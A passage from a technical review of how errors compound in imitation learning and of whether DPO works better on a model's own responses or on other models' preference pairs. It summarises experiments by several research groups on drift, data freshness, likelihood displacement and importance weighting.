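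In the language experiment, by contrast, the imitator's shortfall rose with the length of the response, H, when the number of expert runs was held fixed. A small GPT-2 model received a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to complete it correctly in exactly H symbols. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because longer strings require a more complex policy. They multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices as a rough measure of complexity, and the product rose with H. It rose much less in a driving game where performance declined only slightly with length. These results fit their explanation but do not rule out drift. Long texts are often harder in the same way, so errors that increase with length are not enough to show that a model is drifting.

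The experiments also say little about log loss. In Walker2d and the driving game, an imitator that minimised squared error did about as well.

### What carries over to preference pairs

A small model may be unable to represent a stronger source model, in which case Foster and colleagues' main theorem no longer applies. Spencer and colleagues argue that errors can compound when a limit on the learner keeps its error rate above zero, however much data it has. Foster and colleagues extend their bound to this case by adding a term for the mismatch between the expert and the closest policy the learner can represent. This term measures the mismatch over a whole run, so it usually depends on the run's length, H, even though H does not appear in it explicitly. If the closest policy gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 0.999, the term is −log(0.999^H), or about 0.001H. The bound then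 grows in proportion to H for sparse rewards and to H² for dense ones.

Datasets with many source models may make this problem worse. A pool of 17 models acts like one random expert whose responses vary widely, and an imitator would have to infer from the opening of a response which model probably wrote it.

DPO, however, does not try to imitate. Foster and colleagues bound the learner's loss by the distance between its distribution of runs and the expert's, and DPO can improve a model without reducing that distance. So neither their theorem nor Ross and Bagnell's gives a bound for DPO. Both are more relevant to the fine-tuning on chosen responses that Rafailov and colleagues recommended before DPO for public datasets, because that step is behaviour cloning with log loss.

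The theorem refutes the general claim that training on fixed data from someone else must make errors grow quadratically, but it does not show that DPO on other models' pairs is safe for long responses. Foster and colleagues suspect that the growing errors seen in real language models come from difficulty in learning the expert's distribution, perhaps because of the architecture, the data or the optimisation, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

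### Exposure bias in generated text

In text generation, exposure bias is the mismatch between the text a model learns to continue and the text it writes itself. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) adapted the classical bounds to measure the effect of this mismatch.

The study compared a language model with an "oracle", a second model that stands in for the ideal writer, by measuring the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. If e is the average divergence per token on the oracle's text and errors do not accumulate, the total over l tokens of the model's own text should be l × e. The excess error is the percentage by which the actual total exceeds l × e. In theory, the total can be as high as l² × e.

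The model was the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and the oracle was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a total of 512 tokens per text. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. The excess was 39% when the model sampled normally, 61% when it always chose the most likely token, and 70% with beam search, which looks for a likely sequence.

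These results confirm that errors accumulate, but far less than in the worst case. The theoretical maximum for a continuation of this length is several hundred times le, while the measured totals were 1.4 to 1.7 times le. How the model chose tokens also made a large difference. Repeats made up about 90% of the four-token sequences when it always took the most likely token, compared with 19% when it sampled. An oracle fine-tuned on ordinary articles may also be a poor guide to how to continue a passage that has started to loop.

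*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions. The paper studies models that handle images as well as text. It measures a student's total divergence from its teacher on 1,000 held-out examples, first with the reference text as context and then with the student's own text. The gap between the two totals widened as the responses got longer.

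That result alone does not show that errors compound. If a student is worse by a constant 0.02 per token on its own text, the gap is 2 after 100 tokens and 4 after 200, even though no error has caused another. Compounding would also make the gap per token grow. Arora and colleagues' percentage avoids this problem by dividing the excess by le, and *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of the same measure.

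*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges a pessimistic argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that a response of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance of an error at each token. With e = 0.001, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, whereas a transformer can use its earlier tokens when generating new ones, and error rates sometimes fall later in a response. Tokens also differ in importance. If only a tenth of them could make the answer wrong, a 1,000-token response would have about a 90% chance of being correct.

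*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tests the mechanism more directly by changing what a model appears to have written. It uses a task about DNA in which correcting or corrupting one item leaves the right answers for later items unchanged. The correctness of the opening strongly affected the correctness of what followed. Among openings with the same share of correct items, longer ones were followed by somewhat less accurate text, but this effect was limited. Mistakes therefore seem to lead to more mistakes, but without the unlimited growth that the pessimistic formula predicts. The effect of length is less certain than the effect of correctness, because the experimenters estimated it by statistical adjustment rather than by changing length directly.

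### Software agents and their experts

Drift should be easier to see in agents, because their actions change the environment as well as the text. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that fix bugs by reading files, running tests and editing code over up to 80 turns. The students were two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had already trained on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was also the expert for the larger student, and SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model, was the expert for the smaller one.

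To measure how far students trained on Claude's runs stray from Claude itself, the researchers chose ten problems and generated 50 runs with each model. At every turn, they used an embedding model to convert the full history of each run into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fitted a normal distribution to groups of ten histories from each model and calculated the Fréchet distance between the student's distribution and Claude's:

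‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups, C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is small if the two groups of histories have similar averages and vary in similar ways.

For both students, the distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between different groups of Claude's own runs stayed very low, so noise from the small group sizes does not explain the rise.

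The measurement shows that the students' histories become less like Claude's, but not that the students' actions become worse. Two good programmers can fix the same bug in different ways, and because a history contains every earlier turn, one early difference remains in it for the rest of the run. Runs also end at different times, and the ones still going at turn 40 may be unusually difficult.

The researchers' remedy, on-policy expert corrections, is a variant of DAgger. The student begins a run, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. The researchers keep only runs whose final code passes the tests, and remove those with long repetitive loops. They then fine-tune the student on the expert's part alone. These are the 32-billion-parameter student's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

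| Additional training data | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

When about a third of the expert's runs were replaced with corrected ones, keeping the total almost the same, the student resolved 20 more problems. Each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the advantage is promising but not large. Training the smaller student on corrected runs and some of Claude's original runs raised its score on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of problems, from 13.3% to 17%.

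The data also give some idea of how often an expert can recover from a student's mistakes. When Claude took over from the larger student partway through, 62.3% of runs on the main set of training problems succeeded, compared with 36% when the student worked alone. Many of the student's bad starts were therefore recoverable, which is when DAgger improves on behaviour cloning. The researchers took these problems from Claude's earlier runs, so a fair estimate of the harm the student's mistakes still caused would also need Claude's success rate on the same problems from scratch.

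It is less clear that the corrected runs taught the student to recover. By GPT-5's classification, the model trained only on expert runs got stuck in a loop in 50.0% of the failed runs where it submitted no solution, and the best model trained with corrections did so in 53.7%. Later takeovers, which expose the expert to more of the student's own work, gave resolve rates of 32.4% and 32.6%, versus 31% for early ones. These differences are too small to show a trend.

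Training on the student's own text did not always help either. The larger student performed much worse after fine-tuning on its own successful runs. Training it on both the student's and the expert's parts of the corrected runs, rather than the expert's alone, reduced its score from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit. The student needed to see what to do after its own actions, but imitating those actions did not help it.

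### An agent that learned offline from its own runs

The research agent *OffSeeker* was trained with DPO on fixed preference pairs from its own runs. These pairs contain the kinds of history the agent encounters in use, so it avoids much of the mismatch without online training. Before DPO, the 8-billion-parameter agent was trained to imitate about 33,000 runs from other models.

DPO raised the fine-tuned agent's scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 47.6% to 51.5% on the text-only version of GAIA, is about four questions out of 103. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on the other three.

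These results show that offline preference training can work for agents that take many steps. The researchers did not train another copy of the agent with DPO on pairs from other models, so the results don't show how much the agent gained from learning from its own runs.

The training method may explain why Lauffer and colleagues' student, by contrast, got worse after training on its own runs. Fine-tuning on a successful run reinforces everything in it, including pointless repetition. DPO compares better runs with worse ones, so habits common to both should have less effect. The tasks and models also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

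OffSeeker's accuracy on a Chinese web-search benchmark rose from 3.5% to 30.0% when the researchers raised its context limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Any harm from drifting over long histories was evidently smaller than the benefit of having room to continue.

### Separating drift from low quality

A model that is slightly worse at every step will make more mistakes over a long response, even if no mistake leads to another. Drift, by contrast, means that the model performs worse when it has to continue its own text. One can separate the two by comparing how well the model continues openings it wrote itself with how well it continues openings from the source model.

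Researchers can test for drift by collecting complete responses to the same prompts from the trained model and the source model. They cut each response at several positions, such as after 50, 200 and 800 tokens, and have the trained model finish all of them. A judge who does not know which model wrote each opening scores the results. If the trained model drifts, its continuations of its own openings should fall further behind its continuations of the source model's openings as the cut moves later. If it is simply a weaker writer, it should also do poorly when it continues the source model's openings.

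This comparison is flawed because a strong source model's opening may already contain the hardest part of the solution. The source model should therefore finish both sets of openings too. Suppose that, after 800 tokens, the trained model succeeds from 70% of the source model's openings and 50% of its own, while the source model succeeds from 85% of its own openings and 75% of the trained model's. The source model does 10 points worse from the trained model's openings, so about 10 points of the trained model's 20-point drop probably come from the poorer openings. The other 10 points are evidence of drift and may underestimate it, since the trained model's openings are also unfamiliar to the source model.

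To test whether preference data cause the drift, one could repeat the test on the reference model and on two copies of it trained with DPO. One copy would be trained on pairs of other models' responses and the other on pairs of the reference model's own responses, with the same prompts, judge and number of pairs. If pairs from other models make drift worse, the extra loss should grow fastest with position in the copy trained on them.

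Lauffer and colleagues already have half of the comparison for software agents, since Claude and the larger student have both continued runs that the student started. The closest evidence for DPO is Li and Khashabi's finding that the advantage of on-policy pairs did not grow with response length. But they used AlpacaEval's chat prompts, which rarely call for responses as long as an agent's run, and they compared finished responses instead of continuations from the same position.

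## Is it the source or the quality of the responses that matters?

A developer who replaces a fixed dataset with the model's own responses changes more than the source of the responses. The new responses may be better or worse, the two in each pair are usually closer in quality, and a different judge has often labelled them. Any of these changes could raise or lower the trained model's score. Several groups have tried to find out which one matters by varying them separately.

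### Google DeepMind's comparison

The most detailed early attempt, Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), compared online and offline training on four sets of human preferences. These were OpenAI's summarisation set, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots side by side. The models, from the T5X family, were small by current standards. Most had 770 million parameters, and the largest had 11 billion.

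People cannot label every response that a model writes during training, so the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to predict which of two responses is better, and treated its judgements as the truth. This model relabelled all the recorded pairs. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh responses from the model being trained. Both versions therefore had the same information about preferences.

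Both versions also used the same loss, IPO, which is similar to DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens, whereas IPO's is lowest when the gap is exactly 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, where the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's has grown about 148-fold since the start of training.

Tang and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model rather than at equal compute, since online training uses more compute. As the models diverged from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell, because both online and offline training optimised an imperfect measure of quality. At the same divergence, online training generally gave better results, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was smaller on the Chatbot Arena and harmlessness datasets. Offline training did worse even though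 the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training. Earlier work had tuned that one setting on the summarisation data.

This comparison is limited evidence about training on other models' responses, because Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned the starting model on both responses of every pair. The 770-million-parameter model went through them three or four times, so it had already learned to write like the recorded responses before preference training began. For that model, the fixed dataset resembled its own old samples more than text from an unfamiliar model. The gap is therefore better evidence about the effect of using fresh responses than about the effect of which model wrote them.

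### Replaying the online run

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training did better because it covered more kinds of response. They saved every pair from the online run and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. With the pairs in their original order, the copy reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. With the pairs in random order, it did little better than with the ordinary fixed dataset, even though the responses and labels were the same as in the online run.

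So the order of the responses mattered as well as their content. In the original order, every batch came from the model at that point in its training. After shuffling, the copy trained on some of the final model's responses at the very beginning and some of the starting model's near the end. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped when the researchers shuffled the data more thoroughly. Slightly stale responses therefore seem to work about as well as fresh ones, which helps developers who sample in large batches.

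Another possibility was that the recorded responses were too poor. The final online model wrote much better ones, so the researchers sampled both responses in each new pair from it and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs produced a model that was barely better than the starting model.

This evidence against the view that quality matters most may be weaker than it first appears. Two responses from the same well-trained model may differ very little, and training with a loss that compares responses can teach a model only from their differences. Pan and colleagues' best pairs, by contrast, combined excellent responses with poor ones. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by pairing responses from the final model, at step 4,000, with responses from its checkpoint at step 800, but the wider difference did not help either.

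Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from the step-800 checkpoint worked much better. At least one response in each pair came from a model close to the one being trained at the start, so the first updates used text that the model might write. Even these pairs did not clearly work better than the original dataset, probably because fine-tuning had already brought the starting model close to that dataset.

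The failure of the high-quality pairs also conflicts with the theory behind IPO. In theory, the policy with the lowest loss should favour responses that beat those in the dataset, so strong responses in the dataset should be useful. But the theory assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the dataset. A well-trained model's samples cover only a small part of the possible responses, so the policy's behaviour on the rest depends on how it generalises.

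### Where the gap shrank

The order mattered much less on the Chatbot Arena dataset, where training on shuffled online data performed almost as well as online training.

The results also depended on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiments with a best-of-2 loss, which imitates the better response of each pair and ignores the worse one. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. The ordinary fixed dataset still did worse, except on Chatbot Arena, where it did at least as well. Coverage therefore explains most of the gap under this loss. One plausible reason is that a good response is worth imitating at any point in training, whereas making a response less likely is useful mainly while the model is still likely to write it.

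The gap also narrowed with larger models. The researchers repeated the comparison on three datasets with models of 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same small preference model. On two of the three datasets, the larger models learned almost as much from shuffled online data as from online training. The gap between online training and the ordinary fixed dataset also shrank, but more slowly. The order of the data may matter less for current models, which are far larger, but this evidence covers only three model sizes, and the larger models also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

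### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also serve as a classifier, predicting that the response with the higher implicit reward is better. By the end of training, the offline policies in Tang and colleagues' experiments ranked 60–70% of the recorded pairs correctly. The online policies stayed slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, yet they wrote better responses. Offline checkpoints that ranked more accurately did not tend to write better responses.

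Curci and colleagues found a similar mismatch with pairs from one strong and one weak model. In both cases, the offline loss separated the recorded responses, as designed. Online training never stays with one set of responses long enough to separate them, because as soon as the policy improves on one batch, it starts to write different responses, which make up the next batch.

Separate preference models of the same size ranked responses more accurately than the offline policies did, with 70–90% accuracy on their training data. This may help explain why online training worked without new human labels. But the small preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the recorded responses, which probably contributed to the eventual decline in win rates.

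Tang and colleagues also found that the probability of the recorded chosen responses fell in every kind of run, most sharply in the offline ones. The drop in the offline runs was the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described.

### How probability can leak to unseen responses

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trace this fall to the shape of DPO's loss. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the trained model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and let s be the σ factor that gives more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. For one pair,

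∂L/∂p⁺ = −βs/p⁺ and ∂L/∂p⁻ = βs/p⁻.

If p⁺ is 0.2 and p⁻ is 0.01, the derivative for the rejected response is 20 times as large as the one for the chosen response. As p⁻ approaches zero, s shrinks in proportion to (p⁻)^β, so the derivative for the chosen response also approaches zero. The derivative for the rejected response grows without limit if β is less than 1.

The paper's title refers to three consequences that begin with the letter D: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected responses instead of promoting chosen ones, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. Two answers to the same prompt often share words and patterns, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. Since probabilities add up to 1, whatever the pair loses goes to other responses, good or bad.

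Yan and colleagues trained a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while responses absent from the data gained probability. To imitate on-policy data, they gave a response a starting probability of 0.12, and for off-policy data they gave it 0.02. Responses outside the data gained the least when the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, and the best response then reached a probability of about 0.6. A rejected response that starts out likely takes longer to disappear, so the chosen one has more time to gain. However, the toy network went through its few pairs 500 times, whereas language models are usually trained on each pair once or a few times.

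The growing imbalance between the derivatives matters less than it appears to, because it depends on measuring changes in probability rather than log probability. A neural network produces scores for possible next tokens, and changes in those scores correspond more closely to changes in log probability, where DPO's two pushes are always equal. An appendix to the paper also finds gradients of similar size for individual tokens. In addition, s shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, if the rejected response becomes a thousand times less likely while the chosen one stays the same, s falls only from 1/2 to 1/3.

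Two simpler causes remain. One is the wording that the two responses share. The other is that the chosen response's probability cannot rise above 1, while the rejected response's log probability can fall without limit, so training can always reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with a separate reward model, whose loss pushes both scores equally hard. DPO also pushes its implicit rewards equally hard, but it can lower one response's probability only by raising the probability of others, whereas a reward model can lower one response's score without raising any other.

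### Four combinations of chosen and rejected responses

To test real language models, Yan and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems, and two Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters. The 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, using the official solution as a reference. In the off-policy data, the chosen responses were the official solutions, and the rejected responses came from an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a second test not used in training.

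| Chosen / rejected responses | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Official / Baichuan | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Official / Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Training on pairs written entirely by Baichuan gave the best score, or tied for it, in every column. For the larger model, though, pairs with no Baichuan responses did almost as well. The difference on MATH is 1.3 points, and each score has a standard error of about one point. The larger model's SuperCLUE score fell most with the two mixed datasets, in which one author wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. That is a little surprising if off-policy text is the problem, since the fully off-policy dataset contained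 more of it. The chosen and rejected responses in that dataset also had different authors, so a shortcut based on style does not explain the pattern either.

The smaller model did not write any of these responses, so its results are weaker evidence for on-policy data than they seem. It could not produce enough good answers, so Yan and colleagues reused those from the 33-billion-parameter model. They argue that the two models write similarly because they had the same training data, but the similarity is only partial. The smaller model gave the Baichuan chosen responses an average probability of about 0.40 per token and the official solutions less than 0.20. The model that wrote the chosen responses gave them 0.70. So the smaller model gained from another model's text, apparently because that text was closer than the official solutions to what it would have written itself.

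These runs also weaken the link between falling likelihood and poor results. The chosen responses became less likely with the all-Baichuan pairs, which gave the best scores, and more likely with the other three datasets. Tajwar and colleagues had reported the same contrast between a model's own pairs and UltraFeedback's. Yan and colleagues put more weight on the rejected responses, whose probability fell most slowly with the all-Baichuan pairs. The slowest decline therefore coincided with the best scores, but the four datasets also differ in style and correctness, so the comparison cannot show that one caused the other.

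### Borrowing the first few words

A stronger model's responses can be better than the trained model's own and still too unfamiliar to be useful. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measured both properties. For quality, they used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores one response at a time. For familiarity, they used a consistency weight:

w = exp(the average over all tokens of log[π(yₜ) / Σᵥ π(v)²])

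Here π(yₜ) is the trained model's probability for the token that comes next in the text, and the sum runs over every token v in its vocabulary. The sum equals the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point, so text the model would typically write scores close to 1. On-policy responses usually scored above 0.9, and those from other models below about 0.6.

In the first experiment, the quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral that had learned to imitate good answers but had received no preference training. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took five responses, either from Mistral itself or from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst as a pair. DPO on Qwen's pairs gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO on Mistral's own.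 Sun and colleagues also found that other models' responses were better for an early version of Zephyr.

The order reversed for models that had already been through extensive post-training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% with its own pairs and 46.9% with Qwen's, while Gemma-2-9B-it reached 68.4% with its own and 65.8% with Qwen's. Llama's difference is no larger than the benchmark's usual noise. Qwen's pairs still produced most of the gain that the models' own pairs did, since Llama had started at 22.6% and Gemma at 47.9%.

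InCo-DPO tries to get the benefits of both sources. Qwen writes the first few tokens of a response and the trained model writes the rest, at a slightly lower sampling temperature to keep its text typical. ArmoRM then picks the best and worst of five such responses for the preference pair. This reverses Lauffer and colleagues' method for software agents, in which the student starts and the expert finishes. InCo-DPO is based on the observation that ArmoRM's score for the first 100 tokens of a response correlates with its score for the whole response at 0.81. That figure is somewhat inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two scores identical.

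The win rates rose to 50.6% for Llama with an eight-token prefix and 71.9% for Gemma with a four-token prefix. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, Llama improved from 35.2% with its own pairs to 37.9%, and Gemma from 56.8% to 60.8%. Longer prefixes made the text less typical of the trained model, and the final scores eventually fell.

Wang and colleagues also had Gemma rewrite Qwen's complete answers in its own words. Together, their four datasets for Gemma come closer than most experiments to separating quality from source:

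| Training responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
| Qwen's, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 |
| Qwen's opening, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |

The last three rows have nearly the same average reward, and among them the win rate rises with the consistency weight. The first and last rows have nearly the same consistency weight, and the one with the higher reward does better. Reward and consistency therefore both seem to matter. The evidence is weaker because the researchers searched over learning rates and prefix lengths for InCo-DPO but used another paper's recommended settings for the model's own pairs. The lower temperature explains at most part of the gain, since continuation still reached 70.6% at the temperature used for Gemma's own responses.

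The choice of source model also made a large difference. Gemma scored 65.9% when trained on pairs from Llama-3.3-70B but only 57.2% when trained on pairs from Athene-70B. That difference of almost nine points is larger than the gap between training on Gemma's own pairs and training on Qwen's, so results from one source model are a poor guide to off-policy data in general. The prompts mattered too, since on another set, Infinity-Preference, the scores from Gemma's own pairs and Qwen's were within 0.3 points of each other.

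One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of using a reward model to define quality. Asked to describe a time it changed someone's life for the better, Gemma answered that it was a language model without personal experiences. The reward model, ArmoRM, scored this answer 0.08. When Qwen supplied the opening "A few years ago", Gemma invented a story about volunteering as a tutor, and the score rose to 0.23. The story is false as a factual answer, though a user who wanted fiction might prefer it.

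Wang and colleagues also tried always using a stronger model's response as the chosen one and the trained model's own as the rejected one. They dropped every pair in which the stronger model's response had the lower reward, but the result was still worse than training on pairs of the trained model's own responses. They suggest that the rule distorted the preferences because the trained model's good responses could never be chosen. The model could also have learned to tell the two writing styles apart instead of learning which response was better, since the chosen response always came from the stronger model. The same arrangement had lowered the larger Baichuan model's score on SuperCLUE.

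### Six ways to prepare the data

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) tested response sources more systematically in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, which introduced the training method QRPO. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with several methods, including DPO, and tuned how the data was prepared.

The researchers started with either the original model or a version fine-tuned on a dataset's chosen responses. They then trained it on one of three kinds of pair: the dataset's own, the best and worst of six responses that model had written before preference training, or two of those six picked at random. The paper calls the model's own responses "off-policy" because they were written before preference training, but they are on-policy by this report's definition. For each of the six combinations, the researchers tried nine pairs of learning rate and β and used separate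 validation prompts to choose the best checkpoint. The table shows the average ArmoRM reward after DPO, multiplied by 1,000.

| Preparation | Tülu, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's pairs | 190.3 | 178.3 | 145.2 | 138.1 |
| Own best and worst | 176.1 | 182.0 | 149.1 | 148.4 |
| Own random pairs | 180.4 | 181.0 | 148.5 | 145.8 |
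| Fine-tuned, dataset's pairs | 194.3 | 190.1 | 144.3 | 141.7 |
| Fine-tuned, own best and worst | 190.4 | 189.1 | 145.2 | 148.0 |
| Fine-tuned, own random pairs | 190.7 | 188.3 | 143.6 | 145.4 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses in Magpie-Air, and they were better than either starting model could write. Both models scored highest when they were fine-tuned on the chosen responses and then trained on the dataset's preference pairs. UltraFeedback's responses were worse than the starting models', and on that dataset each model did best with its own responses. This is roughly what one would expect if the better writer is usually the better source of training responses.

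Mistral's results on Magpie-Air complicate that rule. Without fine-tuning, Mistral did better when trained on its own pairs than on the dataset's, even though the dataset's responses were better. After fine-tuning, it did slightly better with the dataset's pairs. Fine-tuning presumably made the dataset's responses more familiar to Mistral, which is why Rafailov and colleagues recommended it. It also improved the responses Mistral then wrote. The source made less difference after fine-tuning, and Tülu's best on-policy result on Magpie-Air went from 10 points below the result with the dataset's pairs to less than 4 points below.

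A larger quality gap within each pair did not always help. On Magpie-Air, Tülu learned more from pairs of its own responses chosen at random than from pairs of its best and worst, but the opposite was true for Mistral.

QRPO's results suggest that the better source also depends on how far training lets the model move from its starting point. Tülu's own responses worked better than Magpie-Air's with β at 0.1, which keeps the model close to that point, but Magpie-Air's worked best with β at 0.003, which restrains it less. Matrenok and colleagues consider the stronger restraint more suitable for large projects, where a model has to keep many abilities, and the weaker one typical of research papers that aim for a high score on one task. Other models' responses may therefore compare more favourably with a model's own in published research than in ordinary practice.

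QRPO also clarifies when a fall in likelihood is a bad sign. It trains on individual responses and replaces each one's reward with its quantile, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. It makes a response more likely only if the quantile exceeds β log[β(exp(1/β) − 1)], which is about 0.77 with β = 0.1 and about 0.95 with β = 0.01. If the training responses come from the starting model itself, only the top 23% should gain probability with β = 0.1.

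In one preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91. They became more likely with β = 0.1 and less likely with β = 0.01 or below, consistent with the thresholds. A good response can therefore lose probability simply because the best policy would write even better ones. The highest chat scores came from very small values of β, at which nearly all the training responses became less likely. But in these runs generalisation determined where the probability went, and they often improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply.

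### Which comparisons are fair

These experiments held different things constant. In the table, "reward gap" means the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, and "compute" includes the computation used to generate them.

| Comparison | Judge | Reward gap | Starting model | Loss and tuning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, online and offline | different | different | same | same loss, more tuning offline | more online |
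| Tang and colleagues, original and shuffled order | same | same | same | same loss, more tuning when shuffled | same per run |
| Yan and colleagues, four combinations | different | different | same | same | different |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral's and Qwen's pairs | same | different | same | same | more for Qwen's |
| Wang and colleagues, continued and own responses | same | not matched | same | same loss, more tuning for continued | slightly more for continued |
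| Matrenok and colleagues, Magpie-Air | same | different | same before fine-tuning | same loss, equal tuning | more for own responses |
| Matrenok and colleagues, UltraFeedback | different | different | same before fine-tuning | same loss, equal tuning | more for own responses |

The cleanest comparison is between the original and shuffled order, because both use the same responses and labels. It shows that freshness can matter in itself, at least for small models with a contrastive loss. But it doesn't test whether another model's responses are worse than equally good ones from the trained model, because the trained model wrote all the responses.

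The Magpie-Air comparison is fair enough for a developer deciding between an existing dataset and new samples. Quality and the reward gap change with the source, as they would in practice. The same judge labelled both kinds of pair, and each source got the same number of tuning runs. The UltraFeedback comparison is less fair because GPT-4 labelled the dataset's pairs, while ArmoRM both labelled the models' own pairs and scored the results. This gives the models' own pairs an advantage unrelated to their source.

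Yan and colleagues' experiment is the hardest to interpret. Official solutions differ from a chatbot's answers in length, style and correctness, and GPT-4 compared the two responses to select pairs only when both came from Baichuan. The results are a reasonable warning against pairing a textbook solution with a model's failed attempt, but they do not isolate the effect of the source.

None of the comparisons between sources matched the reward gap, although Geng and colleagues found that this gap alone could determine whether training helped. Sun and colleagues used the same judge for all their sources but did not match the gap either.

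Comparing the methods at equal compute would probably change some of the rankings. A developer who reuses a public dataset could use the compute saved for more prompts or more training. For new data, a response from Qwen2.5-72B takes about eight times as much compute as one of the same length from Gemma-2-9B. Continuation avoids most of that extra compute because Qwen writes only a few tokens. Wang and colleagues found that two continued responses per prompt worked about as well as five of Gemma's own, so continuation could perform better at equal sampling compute, though the developer still has to run the larger model.

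## Can the mismatch be repaired without new responses from the model?

New samples take time and computation to generate, so several groups have tried to correct the mismatch using only the pairs a developer already has. Their results also help identify its cause. If reweighting the recorded pairs recovers the benefit of on-policy data, the pairs contained enough information and DPO was weighting them wrongly. The pairs lack something necessary if only new samples recover it. The labels could also matter, since developers usually score new samples with a separate reward model, which ordinary DPO does not use.

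Tang and colleagues' test with shuffled data gives some reason to think the problem lies in how the pairs are weighted. The shuffled data included everything the online run had used, but small models learned much less from it. A method that gave each pair more weight when the model was likely to write it might have recovered part of the difference.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another. Let μ be the source model that wrote the responses and π the current model. For any quantity f(y), such as a loss,

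Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y) / μ(y)] · f(y)

where both sums run over all possible responses. The left side is the average of f over the current model's own responses. The right side is an average over the source model's responses, with each one multiplied by its importance weight, π(y)/μ(y). A response that the current model would write twice as often as the source model counts double.

If the source model wrote both responses in a pair independently, the pair's weight is the product of their ratios. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the judge's probability of preferring one response to the other cancels out of the weight, because that probability is the same whichever model wrote the responses.

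The method fails on long text because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the current model gives each token 0.95 times the probability that the source model gave it, a 200-token response has a weight of 0.95^200, or about 0.000035. A pair of such responses has a weight of about one billionth. With a ratio of 1.05 per token, the weight of a single response is about 17,000.

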